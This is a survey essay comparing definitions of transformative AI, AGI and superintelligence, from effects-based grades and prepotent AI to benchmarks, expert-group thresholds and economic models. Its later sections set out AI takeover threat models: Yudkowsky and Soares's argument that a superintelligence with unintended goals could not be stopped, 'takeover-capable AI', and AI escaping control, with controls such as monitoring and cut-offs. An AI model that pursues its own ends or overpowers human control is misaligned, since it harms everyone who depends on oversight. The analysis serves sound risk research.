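By 2018 people were using "transformative" for anything from the industrial revolution to changes in banking. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019, final version 2022), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare four definitions and find all of them somewhat ambiguous. One requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power" but leaves "radical" undefined. Another covers everything between a narrow task and superintelligence. Like Karnofsky, they define AI by its impact because it might change society enormously without reaching human-level ability, but they think a single threshold hides important differences.

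The definitions all require "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group would by then have the will, knowledge and resources to reverse. Electricity is an example, because eliminating it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. The definitions grade change by its breadth, or how many parts of life it touches, and its extremity, or how large it is.

| Grade | What the AI has the potential to cause | Historical comparison |
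|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | nuclear weapons, in their impact on warfare |
| Transformative | practically irreversible change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society" | electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | the same, and extreme enough for radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being, or for reversing trends that seemed practically irreversible | the agricultural and industrial revolutions |

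Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the top grade here, even though the middle grade has the same name. The bottom grade is much easier to reach. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology might be enough to irreversibly change policing and the power of the state. They added that whether it did would depend more on politics than on technology.

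Irreversibility is a useful addition because people can often recover from a large change if they can undo it. But a change can be hard to reverse without being important. The standard keyboard layout, which many people think inferior, has survived since the 1870s, yet it matters far less than the industrial revolution. Irreversibility also depends on what people can do at the time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that radically transformative AI might undo inequalities left by colonialism, which until recently seemed locked in.

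Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave the question of speed to further research, so an AI that took forty years to spread, as electricity did, could reach their middle grade. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* also sets no time limit, defining transformative AI by "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society".

None of these definitions requires the features that people usually associate with superintelligence.

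| Definition | Must it be general? | Must it act alone? | Must it think better than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (2016) | No, a few important domains may be enough | No, though two of the detailed descriptions require that it could | No |
| Growth criterion (2020) | No, but it must automate a wide range of tasks in practice | No | No, it may be somewhat less capable overall |
| Prepotent AI (2020) | No | People must be unable to stop it, but it need not have goals | No |
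| Grades of transformative AI (2022) | No, at any grade | No | No |

The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* contrasts superintelligence and AGI, which refer to capabilities, with transformative AI, which refers to effects on humanity. Someone could still use "superintelligence" for AI with large enough effects, but that definition would have some awkward cases.

### Asteroids and doomsday machines

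The asteroid of case (d) could satisfy both of Critch and Krueger's conditions. A large enough one would transform the Earth more than humanity has, and nobody could reverse the result. It would also act faster than any economic revolution. The only reason it is not prepotent AI is that it is not AI. Something can therefore have extreme and rapid effects without being intelligent, so a definition by effects must also specify "AI" or "mind".

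The word "AI" may not exclude unintelligent machines. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which suits their purpose because an unintelligent machine can still kill people. For example, a doomsday machine could connect a huge store of nuclear bombs to an earthquake sensor and set them off when the ground shakes hard enough. That would be an automated decision with unstoppable effects, but it would require about as much intelligence as a thermostat.

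To exclude the doomsday machine, an effects definition of superintelligence should require that the effects result from the quality of the system's thinking. One test is to imagine replacing the part that decides with something much cruder. The doomsday machine fails because it would be just as devastating with a kitchen timer in place of its earthquake sensor. The pathogen in case (d) also fails, since it has no thinking to replace. But if a mediocre engineer replaced an AI that was inventing new technologies faster than all the world's scientists, most of the effects would disappear. The test does make the definition depend partly on cognition, which definitions of transformative AI were meant to leave aside.

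### Effects from numbers

In the opposite case, (f), a million copies of a system as good as one expert have effects that do result from their thinking, but no copy thinks better than the best humans. Cotra's transformative model fits this case, since she expected many copies of it to transform the economy together. According to the notes to podcaster Rob Wiblin's interview with Karnofsky, machines with human-level intelligence could do most of the world's thinking if there were enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of them.

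A million copies would add about 0.03% to a world workforce of more than three billion, and if they did ordinary jobs, they would hardly change the growth figures. But if they all joined a research field with ten thousand experts, they would multiply its staff by about a hundred. Whether that transformed anything would depend on the field and how well its problems could be divided among researchers.

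Physical limits restrict how much cognitive labour alone can raise output. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of equipment and the level of technology stay the same, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. The limit matters less if machines can also make more equipment and better technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research.

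So the copies in case (f) can meet an effects definition if enough of them do the right work, whether we count them as one mind or a million. They fail a definition that requires a single mind to surpass the best humans. A capability definition is more likely to leave out something important in this case than in the other five.

### Finding out too late

An obvious objection to defining a machine by its effects is that nobody can apply the definition until the effects have occurred. Karnofsky's first detailed description also requires that people come to credit the new technology as the main driver of the transition, which could take a long time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that scholars still disagree about how much of the industrial revolution was due to the steam engine.

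Economic measures have the same weakness. The *Takeoff speeds report* warns that growth lags behind AI capabilities, so signs of danger might appear in the economy long after the dangerous capabilities did. With prepotent AI, this delay would defeat the definition's purpose, because by the time people confirmed that a system met it, they would be unable to stop the system. Critch and Krueger list failing to recognise prepotence before deployment among the errors that could lead to extinction.

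The natural reply is to define the machine by its possible effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone emphasise "potential" because nobody can be certain in advance how a type of AI will affect society, and Critch and Krueger define prepotence by what deployment would cause. The sealed system in case (c) meets a definition based on possible effects, though not one based on actual effects.

This reply works, but somebody then has to predict the effects, and before deployment most of the evidence will be about what the system can do. Cotra's virtual human and Karnofsky's PASTA are both capabilities that stand in for an effect. Effects can reasonably be inferred this way, just as engineers calculate the load that would collapse a bridge from the strength of its parts. But because the prediction depends on knowing what the system can do, an effects definition can't replace tests of capability.

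Defining superintelligence by its effects can help to decide which capabilities matter. The Legg-Hutter score weights tasks by simplicity, and Bostrom's "domains of interest" have no weights. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each cognitive task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020, so anyone with the data can calculate what counts as "80% of cognitive tasks". Earnings are a sensible guide to economic impact but a poor guide to danger, because tasks such as designing pandemics, which hardly anyone does for a living, get almost no weight.

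### When the defences change

A definition by possible effects also makes the label depend on what other people do. If an AI is prepotent only because it could take over the world's power stations, it stops being prepotent once engineers secure them. Critch and Krueger allow for the reverse, where a system can become prepotent after its deployment. They count that moment as a deployment event because people lose control from then on, just as they would if the system had been prepotent from the start.

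A label for danger should change as defences change, because risk depends on both the threat and what it threatens. Measles, for example, is far more dangerous to a population with no immunity than to a vaccinated one. If the label stayed the same after engineers had protected the power stations, it would hide the fact that their work had made people safer.

The reply is less convincing for "superintelligence", which most people take to describe a mind. It would be strange to say that a machine became less intelligent when somebody shut down a power station on another continent, or that a country could create a superintelligence by dismissing its computer security staff. Anyone who defines the word by effects has to accept such statements or use a different term, as Karnofsky, Critch and Krueger did.

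We can partly solve this problem by fixing the date of the world in which we imagine the effects. Karnofsky's detailed definition refers to the jobs of 2016, and Cotra told Filan that she was asking what would happen if somebody "dropped" the model into the world as it was at the time. Bostrom fixed his human baselines at 2014 levels for a similar reason. With a fixed date, the label no longer changes whenever the defences do, but the older the date, the less useful the label is for judging whether people are in danger now.

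## How far above humans, and above which humans, 2023–2026

Bostrom specified the date of his human baselines, but not how large a lead counts as "greatly" or how long the people being compared have to work. From 2023, researchers began to specify such details. Their thresholds differ so much that a machine could be a superintelligence by one definition and fall far short of another.

### One person at a time

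*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
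| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans |

The middle levels are harder to reach than they look because they compare a system with "skilled adults." A system that translates Finnish is compared with people who can translate Finnish, not with the general public. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a general system must also reach the required percentile across most tasks. By that standard, the general systems of about 2024 reached only Level 1. A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

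The Go program of case (a) shows why it helps to have two dimensions. If it beats everyone at Go, it gets the highest grade for performance, but it is not an ASI because it is narrow. The real AlphaGo gets a slightly lower grade, appearing as a narrow system at Level 4 in the part of the table that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that the levels depend on what a system achieves, not how it does so, and that the tasks should have some social, economic or artistic value. A system can therefore be graded even if nobody understands how it works. The paper also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels of it instead. They seem to be right, since a system that could do half of all office work would not be much like either AlphaGo or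 a person.

Level 5 compares the machine with each person separately, and any lead is enough. A machine that was slightly better than the best person at everything, including mathematics, would qualify, even though a team of mathematicians might still outdo it at mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose a lower baseline, the well-educated adult, and described in much more detail how to test for it. They started with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over about a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and drew their ten domains from the rest.

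Within each domain, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists already give to people. Many of the tasks are easy for humans, such as recalling the gist of a story or saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. They specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can check a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Each domain is worth ten points.

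| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but almost all of the gain came from six of the ten domains, and three did not improve. The baseline is one educated person, not the combined knowledge of all educated people, so a machine could score 100 even if every specialist were still better at their own work.

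### More time and more colleagues

Percentiles leave out how long the people had for the task. An expert who has a minute to review a contract may miss a clause they would find in an afternoon. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed calling a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI might answer questions about a short passage better than an expert who has a minute to read it. A one-month AGI would have to beat experts who each spend a month on something like writing a large program.

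Ngo then extended the idea to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats *n* experts working together for time *t*, and he suggested a superintelligence would be roughly a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. Such a system could outdo all of humanity working together for a year, which makes this one of the highest bars anyone has proposed.

Ngo was right to keep the number of experts separate from the time they work. A thousand experts working for one year and one expert working for a thousand years both put in a thousand person-years, but the thousand would do better at surveying every river in a continent, while the one would do better at a problem in which each step depends on the one before, if capable of every step.

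### How large a lead

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced "greatly" with a ratio. It defines an ASI as an AI that exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

We can work this out for chess using player ratings. Suppose the median professional is rated 2,500 and the best player 2,850. A machine would need to lead the best player by twice that 350-point gap, or 700 points, which would put its rating at 3,550. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player who is *d* points behind can expect to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>) per game, counting a draw as half a point. At 700 points behind, the best human would expect fewer than two points from a hundred games.

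The method works for chess because equal differences in rating mean equal expected results. For other tasks, different scales give conflicting answers. Suppose the median professional takes 100 hours to find a fault in a program and the best takes 10. If we compare ratios, the best is ten times faster than the median. Doubling that gap on a logarithmic scale requires the machine to be a hundred times faster than the best, so it must find the fault in six minutes. If we compare hours, the gap is 90 and the machine must beat the best by 180, which is impossible because the best takes only 10. The definition is an improvement on "greatly", but somebody still has to choose a sensible scale for each task.

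### Twenty thousand experts for ten years

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* combines a group, a time limit and a date. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is Level 2 on the scale of Morris and colleagues. They reserve "ASI" for a system that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They give an informal example of how large the groups might be:

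1. The human side consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.
2. They spend ten years on a single problem.
3. They have only the technology and culture of 2010, including its textbooks.
4. The machine must reliably outperform them, and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

With 20,000 experts, the humans put in 200,000 person-years, and the machine must produce a better result in a year or less. That is equivalent to about 550 years of expert work every day. Ngo's requirement is much higher, since eight billion people working for a year put in 40,000 times as much work.

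Nobody is likely to run the comparison. If each expert cost $100,000 a year, one human attempt at one problem would cost $20 billion, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. Testers would instead have to compare the machine with past projects or estimate what a group of experts would have achieved. Genewein and colleagues accept that nobody has found a way to measure general intelligence above the human range with a finite set of tests.

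They also define a group's performance as the best that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether as an ideally sized team or as the best individual. This resolves the case of the chess team of eight-year-olds, because the human side can send its strongest player. An ASI therefore has to write better novels than the best novelist and design better airliners than the largest team of engineers.

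The large corporation in case (e) does not qualify as an ASI. It might consist of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, but an ASI must outperform such an organization.

The million copies of one expert in case (f) are harder to judge. Genewein and colleagues chose a high threshold partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from groups, and they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, so we can count the copies together. In a year the copies put in a million person-years, five times the 200,000, but this is not enough. First, the human side can call on the best individual in each field, and a million ordinary experts may never match that person at, for example, composing music. Second, some steps depend on the ones before them. If such steps take up three of the ten years, copies that think at human speed will need at least three years, however many there are.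 To finish in one year, they would have to think faster or find a way to shorten the sequence.

Genewein and colleagues grant that a system at expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI as they use the terms. The million copies seem to fall into this category.

The sealed system of case (c) has no connection to the world, so it could not run any experiments, while the twenty thousand experts could run them for ten years. Taken literally, the comparison would let the experts win at discovering how a new drug works, even if the system reasoned far better than they did. A more sensible comparison would give the system the same access to laboratories as the experts. The sealed system can then qualify, as it does under Bostrom's definition.

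### Why the experts are stuck in 2010

Like Bostrom, Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the technology humans can use, so that better tools do not keep raising the human baseline. Otherwise, once somebody built an ASI, a group of experts could match it at any task by building their own ASI and asking it to do the work. They point out that this is against the spirit of the term. They think a group starting with 2010 technology could not build an ASI within ten years.

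History supports them, but with only one example. Many thousands of researchers worked on AI in the decade after 2010, using technology that kept improving, and by 2020 they had produced a language model that was bad at arithmetic.

The disadvantage of freezing the technology is that it restricts the people but not the machine. In 2010, finding a protein's structure could take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, now predicts protein structures by computer. A machine that simply ran AlphaFold for a year would far outperform a large group of biologists from 2010 without reasoning any better than they did. The older the date becomes, the more of the machine's lead will come from tools anyone could use. Requiring superiority at virtually all tasks reduces this problem, since new tools do not help equally with every task, but does not remove it.

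Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative that needs no date, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition. Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. Suppose a machine scores 1,000 on some general scale, and a group of people using it scores 1,100. The people still contribute something, so the machine does not qualify, even if they would score only 50 without it.

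They rejected this version because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, since people who use AI to increase their own abilities might still be able to add something to a very powerful system. It could also lead readers to think, mistakenly, that people would no longer matter. Even if humans had no thinking to contribute, it would still take humans to get results from the machine that humans find useful.

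Another problem with this definition is that how much people can add depends partly on how well they understand the machine. If two systems were equally capable, the more alien one might be harder to help and so make people obsolete sooner. The definition would then partly measure how alien a system is.

### What an ASI still could not do

Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list several limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Measurements have finite precision, so nobody can predict some things however well they reason. Moving matter takes time and energy. Some mathematical questions have no general method of solution.

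For other problems, a method exists but takes too long. A delivery van that starts in one of 61 towns and visits the rest before returning has about 4 × 10<sup>81</sup> possible routes, roughly as many as the atoms in the observable universe, or more. No computer could check them all. But limits of this kind often apply only to the worst case or to one way of solving a problem, and dispatchers find good routes every day without checking every one.

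Most of the limits are too distant to settle practical questions. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to infer from these limits whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

One limit on the list, the time that real experiments take, does conflict with the definition. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer is. A machine could meet the tenfold speed requirement for such a task only by learning the answer some other way. Otherwise these tasks must be among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows, and medicine and the social sciences might have many of them.

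### Beating every combination of human skills

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, define superintelligence as part of an economic model. Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* and *From AGI to ASI*, as well as the 2007 formula that scores agents without mentioning humans. In the model, every worker, human or AI, has a list of numbers that record skill at various tasks, with one more number for coordination, the ability to work well with others. An AI is superintelligent if it dominates the convex hull of human capabilities:

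y<sup>M</sup> ≥ y for every y in conv{y<sup>1</sup>, …, y<sup>K</sup>}

- y<sup>M</sup> is the machine's list of abilities.
- y<sup>1</sup> to y<sup>K</sup> are the lists for the K types of human.
- conv is the convex hull, which contains every average that a firm could reach by employing the human types in some proportion.
- ≥ means that the machine is at least as good on every item in the list.

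Suppose there are two types of human and two tasks. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while writers score 1 and 9. On a graph, the hull is the straight line between (9, 1) and (1, 9), and a firm with equal numbers of each type is in the middle, at (5, 5). Imas and colleagues measure a firm's overall competence by the harmonic mean of its average skills, 2/(1/y<sub>1</sub> + 1/y<sub>2</sub>), which is low if either skill is low. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but together they have a competence of 5. If coders, writers and machines all coordinate equally well, four possible machines compare with them as follows.

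| Machine (coding, writing) | Competence | Beats one human (1.8)? | Beats a balanced team (5)? | Superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| (6, 6) | 6 | Yes | Yes | No, coders code better and writers write better |
| (20, 8) | 11.4 | Yes | Yes | No, writers write better |
| (10, 10) | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first machine is more competent than any individual human but loses to two people working together. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of human teams "mosaic intelligence". The second machine beats every team of coders and writers at work that needs both skills equally, because no mixture of the two has a competence above 5. It fails because some jobs may be almost entirely coding, and a human coder would do those better.

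An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so no mixture of people is better at coding than the best coder. The machine therefore dominates the whole hull if and only if it is at least as good as the best human type at each skill separately.

The hull consists of averages, not totals, so 20,000 coders occupy the same point on it as one. A machine barely better than the best human at everything would satisfy the condition, but a single copy of it could not match 20,000 experts working for ten years. In this respect the definition is much closer to Level 5 of Morris and colleagues than to the bar in *From AGI to ASI*. But it allows no exceptions, while *From AGI to ASI* requires only "virtually all" tasks.

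In their worked example, Imas and colleagues also require the machine's coordination to exceed 1, the point beyond which output per worker keeps rising as a firm grows. Their general definition does not include this requirement. The best human coordinator in the example scores 0.97. A machine with skills of (12, 12) and coordination of 0.98 would dominate every human and satisfy the general definition, but in the example it would be only "supercompetent".

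In the model, when the AI becomes better than everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than the average human, the ideal AI firm stays at about seven copies. When its coordination passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market, even if the AI is worse than human specialists at their own tasks. In the superintelligent case, human specialists keep their jobs in a small niche market while human coordinators lose theirs. Imas and colleagues emphasise that these results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. But the results show that an economy can change dramatically without AI that meets the definition of superintelligence.

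### Uneven systems

By late 2026, AI systems could do some tasks that would take a large group of people a long time. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. They also cite a proof from OpenAI about when the equations for fluid flow break down. Some of these results come from the developers' own reports. Genewein and colleagues conclude that current AI is already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

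Scores for professional work show the same unevenness. Imas and colleagues, writing at the end of October 2026, collected comparisons from the previous two years:

- On bounded pieces of work from 44 occupations, leading models tied with or beat experienced professionals 48–71% of the time.
- Commercial legal tools were more accurate than practising lawyers at research, by 80% to 71%, but scored nine percentage points lower on tasks that need judgement about the context.
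- On tests from banking, consulting, law and medicine, models got 67% on tasks they could finish in one go, and 24% on work with many steps.

Some of these tests used models that are now old. In another comparison on the list, AI did four times as well as human experts at two-hour research projects but half as well at projects of 32 to 48 hours. The two-week translation suggests that systems can now manage much longer jobs, at least in programming.

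AI systems also work less effectively together than alone. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Toby Ord in which a team's output grew roughly as *m*<sup>γ</sup>, where *m* is the number of AI agents and γ was between 0.48 and 0.68. If that held at any scale, the million copies in case (f) would produce only about 760 to 12,000 times as much as one copy. Human teams also lose output to coordination, so this does not show that 20,000 experts would win. The estimate also omits how much sooner a large team finishes, which is often the reason for using one.

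An uneven profile gets a different verdict from each definition, because the definitions combine abilities in different ways.

| Definition | The humans to beat | At how many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | every person, one at a time | most |
| Ngo, one year and eight billion | all of humanity for a year | most |
| AI Futures Project | the best human, by twice the gap to the median professional | virtually all |
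| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts for ten years | virtually all |
| Imas and colleagues | the best human type at each skill | all |

GPT-5's overall result depends heavily on how its domain scores are combined. Its average across the ten domains is 5.7 out of 10, which could be read as more than half the ability of an educated adult. It got full marks in two domains and zero in its weakest. A definition that uses "most" depends on something like the number of domains with full marks, while one that uses "all" depends on the weakest domain.

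Critics of the 57% score argue that averaging is the wrong method. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. He notes that many models compensate by using very long inputs or looking things up. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets exceptional ability in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would prevent this, and would give GPT-5 a score of zero.

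A score of zero seems too harsh for a system with full marks in mathematics, and any single number will mislead people, however it is calculated. But the critics are right about the definition. Aguilera Briones observes that the well-educated-adult standard requires a system to match such an adult across the whole profile of abilities, so an uneven system fails it regardless of its average. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, but late in 2026 Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among the clear limitations of current models, along with very long tasks and robust planning.

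Making more copies of a machine does not correct its weaknesses. People have different strengths and weaknesses, so a firm can pair a coder with a writer. A million copies of a machine with skills of (9, 1) still have average skills of (9, 1) and a competence of 1.8. A developer can combine different models to get around this, but only if one of them has the missing ability.

For the same reason, the label could change suddenly. In the example with coders and writers, the machine at (20, 8) would become superintelligent if its writing rose from 8 to 9, but not if its coding rose from 20 to 200. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because its strongest abilities will have passed the human level long before its weakest one reaches it. If long-term memory turns out to be the last serious weakness, a single advance in memory could move a system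 past several of these thresholds at once.

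## Intelligence or power as the source of danger, 2025–2026

Two works published in 2025 disagree about how much would follow from crossing such a threshold. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect machines to become much more capable, but think people can decide how much power to give them. The disagreement is partly about words, because the book uses "intelligence" to mean something close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call "power".

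### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define an intelligence as anything that does two kinds of work: predicting what it will observe, and steering the world towards some outcomes rather than others. They group intelligences by what they do, just as one could group a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles because all three turn some other kind of energy into motion, though they have little in common inside.

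Prediction has an objective score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance the sky is blue. If her score were the probability she gave to what she then saw, she would do best to exaggerate, because saying 100% would score 0.8 on average and saying 80% would score only 0.68. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, she does best by saying what she believes, because anyone who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. The logarithmic score also gives the same total however she divides up her predictions. If she gives 80% to a blue sky and, independently, 50% to dry ground, she gives 40% to both, and log 0.8 + log 0.5 = log 0.4. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no other rule has both properties.

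Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because they check their predictions against the same world. But two equally skilled generals may fight on opposite sides of a war. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved, roughly, that any agent that doesn't waste its opportunities acts as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which records how much it values each outcome. Unlike the probabilities, the values have nothing like evidence to correct them.

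This is the main reason Yudkowsky and Soares think that more capable AI will not automatically be safer. More data and computing power tend to fix an AI's mistaken predictions, but not its mistaken goals. They also don't think developers could avoid the problem by building a machine that only predicts, because predicting the physical world well sometimes requires steering, such as designing an experiment, noticing that it needs stronger magnets and changing plans.

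Another page of the supplement, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, distinguishes two levels of AI above human intelligence. A superhuman AI outperforms the most competent humans in a fair comparison across a wide range of difficult tasks, though it may be only mildly smarter and may still lose at a few. A superintelligent AI "vastly outstrips human intelligence", and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that neither individuals nor real groups of people could compete with it in any practically important domain. The book mostly uses the two terms interchangeably.

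By this standard, the Go program of case (a) does not qualify as a superintelligence because it steers only a game board. The corporation of case (e) does not qualify because it is one of the groups that a superintelligence must beat. The sealed system of case (c) qualifies if a fair comparison gives it the same access to the world as its human rivals.

The argument for extinction, part of which *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* outlines, has four main steps:

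1. Superintelligent machines would pursue ends.
2. Those ends would not be what any human intended or asked for.
3. Machines pursuing them would destroy what people need to live, for example by covering the Earth with infrastructure whose waste heat boils the oceans.
4. People would be unable to stop them.

The definition already contains most of step 4. War and politics are surely practically important domains, so a machine that met the definition would beat any army or government that opposed it. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for this assumption in a later chapter of the book. For a reader who accepts the definition but doubts the argument, the questions are whether anyone could build such a machine, and whether a merely superhuman AI, which might still lose to a large group of people, would be enough for the other steps.

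They answer critics who call "intelligence" too vague for this discussion by saying that a forest fire burns people even if they don't understand its chemistry. They are right that something can be dangerous before anyone has defined it. However, people deciding whether to train the next AI system need to know what to look for, because they can't see the danger the way people in a burning forest can see the fire.

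### Outthinking one person and outthinking everyone

Some people who share these fears think "superintelligence" now covers too much. The usual sense includes an AI only somewhat smarter than any human, which they believe humanity might build and survive. They use "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that far exceeds humanity as a whole and could outthink it strategically. They also worry about the weaker kind, because many copies of it might gradually gain influence just by being useful, or might build an overwhelming superintelligence.

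One problem with the new term is that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends on our defences as well as on the AI, whereas "superintelligence" describes only the AI. Supporters of the term see this as an advantage because it reminds people that they can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building the AI or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm. Critics answer that the level of ability still matters when choosing precautions. If an AI is so capable that no safeguard would hold, the only useful precaution is not to build it. If it could only design such an AI, and would need enough computers to do so, people can keep the computers away from it.

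One alternative term is "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly without specifying how the machine thinks. Its supporters point out that individuals have conquered much of the known world despite being smarter than their contemporaries in only a few ways. The term defines AI by its possible effects, as Critch and Krueger's "prepotent AI" does, although prepotent AI need not take charge of anything.

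An AI would not need to exceed humanity's total ability to take over, because humanity has never acted as a whole. If an AI had a tenth of the total ability of everyone alive, by some reasonable measure, and people coordinated a twentieth of that total against it, the AI would be twice as capable as its actual opposition. A government that waited for an AI to meet Ngo's standard of outperforming eight billion people for a year would probably wait too long, though the standard may be a good definition for other purposes.

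### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a difficulty with definitions like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. When somebody asked him what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by that definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

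Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects firms run by AI to outcompete other firms in the ordinary way, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone.

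The Stalin example refutes the view that intelligence can be measured by what people achieve from the positions they actually hold. It is less effective against Legg and Hutter's definition, which averages an agent's success over many environments, because Stalin would have no secret police in most of them. To compare him fairly with a physicist, we would have to put both in the same position many times and see who got more of what they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares also specify a fair comparison.

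Patel also observes that developers mostly train AI systems to be good at valuable tasks such as coding, and that the best programmers do not run the world. This is harder to answer. One reader of his essay replied that intelligence is not a weak influence on power just because other traits matter too, and asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader added that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer memories between copies. Such an AI might need fewer people to trust it than a president does.

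### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this debate should be about power, the ability to modify one's environment, and they would rather stop using the word "intelligence". Modern people can change the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools, though their bodies and brains differ little from those of their distant ancestors. In that sense, they are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

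A month later, *AGI is not a milestone* defined capability as "the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly". Capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on the environment in which people put the system. The paper used the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example. His description includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which somebody has to allow the AI to do.

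The sealed system in case (c) therefore has great capability but almost no power. The pathogen in case (d) is the reverse, and it shows that the dangers of power are not unique to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared catastrophe as a sequence in which growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. They accept that capability is likely to grow indefinitely, but they want to stop it from leading to greater power. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about preventing either step, which is why they want nobody to build a superintelligent machine.

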